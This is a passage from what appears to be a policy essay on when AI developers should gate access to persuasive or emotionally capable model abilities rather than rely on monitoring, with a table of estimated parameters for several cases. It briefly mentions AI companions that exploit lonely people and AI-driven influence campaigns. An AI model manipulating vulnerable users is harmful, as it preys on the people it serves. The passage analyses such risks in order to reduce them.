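|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining a model to persuade | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 times the benefit |
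| A therapy chatbot, limited to clinics | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 2.6 times the benefit |
| Ordinary understanding of feelings | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 8 times the benefit |

Gating works best when few people have a legitimate need for an ability and most of them can prove it. Retraining a model to persuade fits these conditions fairly well, since a charity or public health agency could explain its project to a developer. A model's ordinary understanding of feelings meets neither condition, because almost everyone benefits from it and few could document why they need it.

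The gate also has to prevent harm that monitoring would miss. Monitoring detects influence campaigns more easily than AI companions that exploit a few lonely people, so a gate adds less against campaigns. A gate helps with companions only if it screens their makers, because screening the lonely people would prevent almost none of the harm.

Open-weight models also reduce s. If everyone a gate turns away can download something equally good, the gate prevents no more harm than monitoring does, so it isn't justified however severe the harm. A gate is therefore most useful for abilities that depend on the newest models or on data only the provider has, such as a year of someone's conversations. A developer should also set a date to review the gate, because an open-weight model may match the gated one within months.

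H is the hardest term to estimate, because there is little evidence so far of large-scale malicious use, and Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's influence in one area doesn't predict its influence in another. A developer would need a separate estimate for each use. Where the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, such as a suicide, it makes sense to restrict access at first and loosen the restrictions as evidence comes in. If the likely harm is a changed opinion that fades within months, open release with monitoring is the better starting point.
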